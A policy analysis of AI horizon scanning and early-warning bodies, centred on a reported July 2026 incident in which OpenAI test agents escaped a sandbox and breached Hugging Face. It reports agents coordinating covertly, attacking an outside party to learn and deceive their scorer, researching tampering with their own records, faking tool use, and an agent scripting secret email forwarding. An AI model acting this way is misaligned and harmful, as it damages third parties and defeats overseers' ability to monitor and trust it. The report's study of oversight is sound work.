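British foresight covers more of the subjects that matter for AI than any of the bodies discussed so far. The 2026 scenarios deal with jobs, chips, military rivalry, open models, public opinion and what happens if two American companies dominate the market. The testers and scientific panels each leave out several of these. A foresight team can also show how these subjects affect each other. In the "Transformation Economy" scenario, for example, AI systems are fairly safe, but Britain's economy suffers because workers lose their jobs and profits go abroad.

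The Government Office for Science has less to offer on what AI companies are doing now. In its 2023 paper, it acknowledged that the companies building frontier AI may know more about the next generation, and that monitoring would remain difficult for people without access to models in development. It also listed the speed of change, secrecy about training data and a shortage of good tests as obstacles. Working with the AI Security Institute in 2026 helped, because the institute's testers could correct at least some mistakes, but the foresight team still has to rely on what the testers are free to share.

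A foresight unit is also slow unless someone makes it scan continuously. The Government Office for Science recommends continuous scanning as best practice, and warns that a scan compiled only from other people's scans will be out of date. A single six-week scan would be fast enough for most purposes, but the two sets of scenarios were much further apart in time. The testers' knowledge would be more useful if the foresight team met them every month and sent ministers a few pages, without waiting for the next full set of scenarios.

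### A one-off European report

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the president of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report", a single, highly visible exercise in thinking about AGI. The researchers first published the proposal with RAND Europe, a policy research institute, after reviewing about 300 documents between July and November 2025.

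They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and judged that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They concluded that Europe was not ready. Its AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders, and it had only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. European governments also had limited awareness of what the most advanced systems could do, a gap that a horizon scanner would fill.

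The proposed report would address how Europe can gain economically from AGI without depending on other countries, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can help keep the world stable. Negele and colleagues proposed a report rather than a list of measures, and modeled it on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness.

Draghi's example shows why a one-off report might work. He had been Italy's prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had asked for his advice, so European leaders had to respond to him. A foresight unit rarely gets that much attention. Von der Leyen is also already interested in advanced AI. She said in 2025 that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected it in 2026.

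A one-off report would, however, be a poor early warning. Draghi's took about a year, which is too slow for tracking what AI can do. The team would also disband afterwards, and Europe's awareness of new AI systems would decline again. The report would be more useful if it concentrated on questions whose answers change slowly, such as who pays for computing power and which powers the Commission would need in an emergency. The Commission could then ask its permanent foresight staff to track AI capabilities and tell the president whenever one of the report's assumptions failed.

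## How did these bodies respond when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, where researchers share AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. The test has 898 problems, 198 of which no model had solved, according to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

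Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts OpenAI's response. After losing access to Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own infrastructure and continued there until 19 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and staff found evidence on 20 July that the company's own agents were responsible. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

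### Who published what, and when

The companies published most of the early accounts. OpenAI (2026) published its admission on 21 July and added details as it learned more. Hugging Face released a technical post-mortem on 29 July. On 5 August, OpenAI staff spoke about the incident at the Black Hat security conference, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) turned their talk into a public timeline, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

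Two public bodies responded within ten days, but neither had evidence of its own. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, which uses machine-written summaries, has an entry titled *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026), dated the day OpenAI admitted the incident. On 23 July, the Italian AI research institute AI4I (2026) called the incident an important warning and asked for national research institutions to take part in independent assessments.

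The two most detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a 91-page analysis.

| Date | Publisher | Publication | Evidence | Days after 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosure of the breach | Its own systems | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Admission of responsibility | Its own records | 5 |
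| 21 and 25 July | OECD | Two entries in its incident monitor | News reports | 5 and 9 |
| 23 July | AI4I | Statement | None of its own | 7 |
| 29 July | Hugging Face | Technical post-mortem | Its own systems | 13 |
| 4–5 August | UK AI Security Institute | Account of failures in its own tests | Its own tests | 19–20 |
| 5 August | OpenAI | Conference talk | Its own records | 20 |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Technical report | Its own records | 41 |
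| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | Outside investigation | Records that OpenAI supplied | 41 |
| 21 September | UN scientific panel on AI | First thematic brief | Both companies' disclosures, METR's findings and wider research | 67 |

The UN panel's 67-day lag consisted of 5 days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, 36 more before the August reports came out, and 26 between those reports and the brief. For at least three-fifths of that time, the best evidence was not yet public. A faster panel could have saved some of the last 26 days, but it could not have shortened the first 41.

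An earlier brief would also have misstated the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported the common explanation at the time, that the agents had searched Hugging Face for answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any problem within hours of finding one another. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to detect their cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check their methods, so hiding the cheating did not raise their scores.

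An official who believed the July explanation would have told companies to hide their answer keys better. The August findings point to the harder problem of agents working together to deceive the system that was judging them.

### The UK institute's own accidents

The British AI Security Institute's publication in early August concerned unauthorised actions that agents had taken in its own tests with live internet access. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that the incidents involving the institute were separate from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's admission two weeks earlier may have influenced when the institute published, but the dates alone don't show whether it did.

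The institute's account was still valuable for understanding the breach. It was a public body's account, based on its own evidence, and it showed that an experienced testing team outside OpenAI could also fail to contain its agents. This made the breach harder to dismiss as one company's carelessness. However, the institute does not appear to have published an investigation of the breach itself, although it has more technical staff than any other scanner compared here.

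### Three investigators, six days

The only outsiders known to have studied the agents' records in depth came from the non-profits METR and Redwood, at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and they took no payment.

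OpenAI also decided what the investigators would examine. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini describes a narrower period that began on 7 July. Both periods leave out the start of the behaviour, which OpenAI traced back to May, more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. They also leave out the six days after 13 July when the agents continued to attack OpenAI's infrastructure. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose and what the agents did inside the company afterwards.

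In November the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the escaped agents had taken control of "a large part of OpenAI" (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). He may be right, but METR and Redwood did not investigate the days he was describing, so no outside investigation supports his claim.

Within their scope, the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. About one agent in five researched how to tamper with records of its own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts examined contained faked tool use. Some agents acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task and joined anyway, while a few refused. OpenAI could redact the analysis before publication, but the investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, though both non-profits would lose a lot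 of credibility if it were false.

OpenAI acknowledged in its report that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. But it did not publish its instructions to the agents, as Forlini pointed out, so readers can't judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to cheat.

### What the UN panel's brief added

The UN panel had no transcripts, so it could interpret the breach but not add new facts about it. Its most useful contribution was to distinguish two kinds of failure. Failures caused by missing knowledge or random mistakes usually decline as a system becomes more competent, but failures caused by a capable system pursuing a goal its users did not intend may get worse, because better planning helps it reach that goal. The panel put the breach in the second group, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are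 'Unraveling'*. A minister could conclude that waiting for better models will not solve the problem.

The brief also argued that a local failure could spread across borders, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle accidents, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and presented these practices as options rather than recommendations (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*). OpenAI had little reason to explore these issues, and METR and Redwood had been asked a narrower question.

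The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The United Nations said in its press release that the panel did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That position is defensible, but a finance minister deciding how much to spend on prevention would have wanted at least a range of expert estimates.

The panel's boldest claim was that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The breach is weaker evidence for this than the wording implies, because OpenAI had switched off some of its usual protections for the test. OpenAI claimed in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the breach showed that agents without those protections are dangerous, but not whether the best existing safeguards would have stopped them.

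OpenAI's claim is also open to doubt. Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, argued that detecting bad behaviour in one record is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions of them (Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*). Someone could test the guardrails by running them on all the records from those weeks and counting the alarms and how many were false, but the UN panel lacked the records to do this.

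The panel also could not verify its gravest concern, that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own. OpenAI reported that unintended communication between agents rose sharply during training, which fits the concern. To confirm it, investigators would have to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. The panel's three members could not have done this work in six days. METR listed it as part of a full investigation, which it said could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

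When the brief came out, Secretary-General Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The panel has promised to update the brief, so it could still make corrections if those experts offered evidence.

### Who stayed silent

Five of the bodies compared here appear to have published nothing of their own about the breach as of 30 November 2026, 137 days after the disclosure. Their reasons differ, and some of them may have worked on it privately.

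The **US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** was the public body best placed to investigate, because it already had a testing agreement with OpenAI, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face have major operations in the United States. It may have briefed officials in private, but the public can't tell. Its small budget would have made a large investigation difficult.

**The Government Accountability Office.** In September 2026, members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for answers about the breach (Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Asking GAO to update its September 2025 brief on AI agents would have been an obvious alternative.

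**The International AI Safety Report.** A Key Update in September could have corrected the February edition's outdated statement about loss of control. OpenAI and Hugging Face had reviewed that edition, so Bengio and his colleagues already had contacts at both. Bengio responded to the breach, but as co-chair of the UN panel.

**The EU AI Office** enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but it may have had no legal basis to demand a report. Küsters argued that the act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, so the breach probably falls outside its reporting rules. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also raised the possibility that European rules do not cover the internal model that OpenAI blamed. Excluding tests before release leaves out some of the most dangerous moments, because companies often test their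 strongest models then, with fewer safeguards.

**Foresight units.** No foresight unit seems to have revised its AI scenarios after the breach. These units could have told ministers which of their scenarios it made more likely, which would have taken a few days. They had less reason than the other bodies to publish an account of the breach, since they have no transcripts or testers.

### Who had warned of it

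There had been many general warnings. Raj recalls in *Why OpenAI's rogue agent has the tech world worried* that Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had written for years about machines that pursue a badly specified goal by harmful means. They were right about the mechanism but did not say when it would appear or which systems would show it first.

The scanning bodies came closer to anticipating the breach. On 1 July the UN panel wrote that there were no guarantees that agents would obey instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating (Rudaw). It also observed that governments depend on what developers choose to disclose (Kumari, *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*). The breach confirmed both points within three weeks. Before the breach, the International AI Safety Report had also warned about models that exploit loopholes in tests, and the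 UK institute had reported findings about an agent in its sandbox.

None of these bodies seems to have warned specifically that a test inside a leading company could cause an attack on outsiders. They worried that tests would fail to reveal dangerous abilities and that agents would cause damage once in use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, came closest in subject by listing secure infrastructure for evaluations as a priority. It is dated July, the month of the breach, so it may have come too late to count as a warning.

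OpenAI had the most specific early sign. According to Constantin, its staff saw models escape their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. No public scanning body could have detected these signs unless OpenAI had reported them. If OpenAI had done so, the testers would have had about six weeks to ask whether the sandbox was safe.

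The incidents also became public in the wrong order. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) called the Hugging Face break-in the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish. But an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government agency in June, which evidently became public only later. A scanner that counted only disclosed incidents in mid-July would have concluded that the Hugging Face break-in was the first of its kind.

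### What one case can and can't show

The case is decent evidence about the effect of access, because what each organisation produced clearly depended on what it could see. The companies published first-hand facts, the invited investigators corrected the account of the motive, and the UN panel interpreted their work. The case does not show that a legal right to inspect the records would have produced answers sooner. Investigators with full powers might have taken months, though they could have published basic facts along the way, as METR suggested.

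It is weaker evidence about speed. The UN panel has written only one brief, on an event its co-chair had warned about for years, so a brief on an unfamiliar subject could easily take longer. The 41 days also reflect the company's choice to cooperate while journalists and senators were paying close attention.

METR and Redwood showed that investigators can be independent enough to publish damaging findings about the company that invited them. But OpenAI had already admitted responsibility and had something to gain from looking open. A company that still hoped to hide an incident would probably not have invited investigators, and they would have had no power to demand access.

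The case provides the least evidence about early detection, the main purpose of horizon scanning, because the victim had announced the breach before any of these bodies reacted. Less publicised disclosures would be a better test. On 18 November, for example, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training meant to protect models from malicious instructions had caused the behaviour. A body that investigated this behaviour before it caused harm would deserve more credit than one that explained the Hugging Face breach two months later.

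## What would make governments act on a scanner's warning?

If a government acts on an early warning about AI while evidence is limited, it may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, it may be too late to limit the harm. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report called this the "evidence dilemma". The UN scientific panel put more weight on the risk of waiting. It said in July that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

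Bengio's team also mentioned a partial solution, early-warning systems that set off agreed measures when new evidence of a risk appears. Such a system helps only if governments respond to it, and researchers who study wars and disasters have found that governments often don't.

### Why governments ignore sound warnings

Roberta Wohlstetter's classic study *Pearl Harbor* (1962) found that American officials had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack in 1941, but that these were buried among many more irrelevant or misleading reports and stood out only afterwards. Richard Betts went further in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), arguing that in the best-known intelligence failures, the decision-makers who received the analysis most often made the crucial mistakes, and the people who collected the information seldom did.

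Research on preventing wars supports the same conclusion. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), Alexander George and Jane Holl observed that leaders may be unreceptive to a warning because taking it seriously would force them to make an unpleasant decision. A warning can therefore be salient, credible and legitimate, the three qualities that Cash and colleagues identified, and still fail because leaders want to avoid that decision.

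The destruction of the Colombian town of Armero is one of the best-documented cases. In 1845 a mudflow from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz killed about a thousand people on the site of the town. The volcano became restless in late 1984, and in October 1985 scientists completed a hazard map that showed Armero in the path of another mudflow. The volcano erupted shortly after nine in the evening on 13 November, and the mud took more than two hours to reach the town. Higher ground was close by, but no clear order to leave reached most of the residents, and more than 20,000 people died.

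In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (1990), the geologist Barry Voight reconstructed the decisions and concluded that the scientists had foreseen the hazard accurately but could not say precisely when it would strike. The authorities were unwilling to accept the economic and political damage of an early evacuation or a false alarm, so they put off the decision until the last possible moment, which they had no reliable way to recognise. They faced the evidence dilemma, because the evidence they lacked was the eruption itself.

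Six years later, about a month before the main eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, scientists published a scale of five alert levels and stated plainly what each one meant. Officials widened the evacuation zone as the level rose. The US Geological Survey estimated that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives. Part of the difference from Ruiz was that Pinatubo gave clearer signs over ten weeks than Ruiz gave in its last hours. But officials at Pinatubo had also settled much of the argument about what a warning meant before they had to act on one.

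### How many false alarms are too many?

The authorities in Colombia had some reason to fear a false alarm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed more people in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

A scanner of AI would raise many false alarms even if its staff were good, because the developments that matter most are rare. Suppose a team examines 200 signals a year, and 4 of them call for a fundamental decision, such as a new law. The team catches 3 of the 4 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 196, which is about 20. Only 3 of its roughly 23 flags are correct, so a minister who acted on every flag would be wrong about seven times in eight.

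The team could set a stricter or looser threshold. It could also send every flag to a second group for a close look. The last two columns of this table apply if the second group keeps nine in ten of the real signals and one in ten of the false ones.

| Threshold | Real signals flagged | Other signals flagged | All flags | Share right | Warnings after a close look | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
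| Strict | 2 of 4 | 2% | 6 | 34% | 2 | 82% |
| Middle | 3 of 4 | 10% | 23 | 13% | 5 | 58% |
| Loose | 4 of 4 | 30% | 63 | 6% | 9 or 10 | 38% |

Of the thresholds used without a close look, the strict one gives a minister the most reliable warnings but misses half of the real signals. A loose threshold followed by a close look keeps an average of 3.6 of the 4 real signals, against 2 for the strict threshold alone, and 38% of its warnings are right, against 34%. This works like Etzioni's two-camera scheme, in which a wide-angle camera flags possible signals readily and a close-up camera applies a stricter test.

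At two person-weeks each, 63 close looks would keep nearly three people busy all year. They help only if the second group has different evidence. Analysts who reread the same news stories would repeat the first group's mistakes, whereas a testing institute could run the model.

The right threshold also depends on what the government does with a warning. Weather forecasters' customers take a precaution if the probability of the harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If a close look costs £50,000 and might prevent a loss of £50 million, it is worth doing at any probability above 0.1%, so a 13% flag easily justifies it. If ordering a company to withdraw a model would cost £1 billion and might prevent £5 billion of damage, the government should want a probability of at least 20%. The 13% flag would not justify that order, but a warning that had survived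 the close look would.

The 4 in 200 is invented, and nobody knows the true figures for AI. But a scanner could estimate its error rates by recording every signal it flagged or discarded and checking the list a year later. If it told ministers in advance that most of its early flags would be wrong, they would have less reason to stop listening after the third mistake.

### The EU's qualified alert

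The European Union has the strongest formal link between scanning experts and a government with power over AI companies. Its AI Act created a scientific panel that can send the European Commission a "qualified alert", and the Commission appointed 60 experts to it in June 2026. According to Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti*, they serve in a personal capacity for 24 months, which the Commission can renew, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and effects on society among their fields.

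The Act requires members to be independent of AI providers and to publish their declarations of interests, which the UN panel has not done. Several members still know the companies well. Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Bengio is also a member, and this is the third body he sits on that warns governments about AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the EU panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

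Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", the category that carries the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The second ground for an alert lets the panel flag a model that is just as capable but was trained with fewer operations. An alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the company.

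The Act sets no voting threshold for alerts and leaves the procedure to an implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted in March 2025. The required majority matters for the same reason as the threshold in the table. If half of a 60-member panel has to agree, five specialists in biological weapons who see something alarming must first persuade 25 colleagues, many of them from other fields. An alert only invites the Commission to take a closer look, so by the cost rule above it should not need near-unanimity.

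After an alert, the Commission may use its enforcement powers once it has informed the board of member states' representatives. It can demand documents, test the model itself or through outside experts (including panel members), and ultimately order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act does not oblige the Commission to do any of these things, or to explain publicly why it has not.

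The panel does not appear to have issued any alerts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a news item about a meeting on 23 November, describes the panel's work on this summer's incidents but mentions no alerts. The panel had a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, and has since contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as a first for the Act.

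So the panel has had some influence without using its formal power, which is reasonable here because nobody needed an alert to learn about the Hugging Face break-in. The requests also suggest that the Commission thinks it has some legal authority over tests inside companies, which Küsters had doubted. However, the special meeting took place 85 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, later than the UN panel's brief. Part of the delay is explained by the Commission's enforcement powers, which began only on 2 August.

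An alert would be more valuable for a development that the Commission had missed, but the panel cannot question a company directly. It must submit a reasoned request to the Commission, which may then ask the company for the information.

### A call to convene states

No comparable link exists at the global level. The most prominent proposal for one came on 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel published its brief. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a one-page declaration at the UN General Assembly (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The declaration asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an institution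 that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. News reports, including dpa-AFX's, mistakenly counted 22 countries. Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa were on the list. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the United States, China, Britain and France were not, and that the leaders had created no agency and specified no thresholds.

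Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also preferred that model but was open to other forms, so that nobody would reject the idea just because it sat under the UN (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). He evidently had the US government in mind. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

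The main follow-up so far is a declaration that President Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch list includes Britain and France, which were absent in September, but only five of the September countries. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google and Meta did not. The American treasury secretary took part without signing.

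The Paris text cites the September call and is more specific about warnings. The signatories committed to rapid alert systems and recognised the value of sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm", meaning near misses. They also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The sandbox escapes OpenAI's staff saw in May would have counted as precursor signals.

However, the thresholds and the institution disappeared, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's statement also included no timetable or sanctions, although Burnham wants AI to be prominent when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

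The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, issued in September 2025 by a large group of scientists and public figures, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI. It left governments to choose the lines, which a Gizmodo article called the hard part. With a month to go, they have not agreed on a list. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, made a narrower request for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents (Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)).

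### The case against formal triggers

When a warning formally triggers action, issuing it becomes a political act, because everyone knows what will follow. The World Health Organization's emergency declarations are an example. In 2009 the organisation declared a swine flu pandemic that proved fairly mild, and European parliamentarians accused it of exaggerating. It learned of the Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior officials had considered a declaration in June and hesitated, partly because they feared angering the affected countries and damaging their economies.

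The Ebola case also shows how scanners grow cautious. Experts who know that their alert will close borders or take a popular product off the market will want to be very sure before they send it. The criticism of 2009 may have contributed to the delay in 2014, though this is hard to establish.

The best reply is to attach mild consequences to early warnings and severe ones only to confirmed findings, in line with the cost rule and the Pinatubo scale's use in practice. The first consequence could be a duty to respond. Under the UK's Climate Change Act, for example, the government must respond to its independent advisers' progress report by 15 October each year. A minister can still reject the advice, but has to do so in public. The 14-day deadline in H.R. 10946, by contrast, would bind the office that gives the advice, not the members who receive it. A duty to respond won't make a reluctant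 government want the advice, which Goldman considered the hard part, but it makes silence more awkward.

Outdated thresholds are a more serious problem for AI than for the atomic agency that Stubb and Støre admire. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and the physics behind that figure will not change. AI capability thresholds have no comparable physical basis. In October 2025 the best agents had a time horizon of a little over two hours. If states had agreed then to meet once an agent reached 16 hours, which would have seemed far off, an agent would have crossed the threshold by May 2026, probably before the states had settled the arrangements for meeting. A 40-hour threshold would be useless now because METR cannot reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

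The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has also become dated. Only a few models had passed it when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, had counted more than 30 by mid-2025. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law, and the panel's second ground for an alert covers models that fall below it.

Developers could also influence whether a model crosses a threshold, because test scores can depend on how many tokens the testers allow and whether the model recognises the test. An institution that relied on developers' own measurements would give them a reason to measure badly.

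Triggers based on events avoid some of these difficulties. "An AI agent has gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems" will mean the same in 2030 as it does now, and states that had adopted this trigger would have had to meet in July 2026. But by then the harm has already begun. Near misses, such as an agent escaping its sandbox without reaching anyone outside the company, would give more notice if companies had to report them.

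Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objects that negotiating a global agreement takes years while companies carry on, and that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible conduct (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Virkkunen thinks the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

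Spielkamp is probably right about the next year or two, since the EU can already send requests and impose fines while the UN is still deciding on wording. But prosecutors need a victim and a broken law, so they cannot respond to a development that is still legal and has not yet hurt anyone.

Triggers have a similar limitation, because negotiators can write one only for a danger that somebody has already imagined. No list drawn up in 2025 would have included 1,200 test agents passing messages through an unsanctioned channel. The AI Act's first ground for an alert handles this better than a list of thresholds would, since a "concrete, identifiable risk" can be something that nobody foresaw. However, the Act says only that the Commission "may" act after an alert. A short amendment could require the Commission to answer each alert in writing within a fixed period, while leaving the experts free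 to decide when to issue one.
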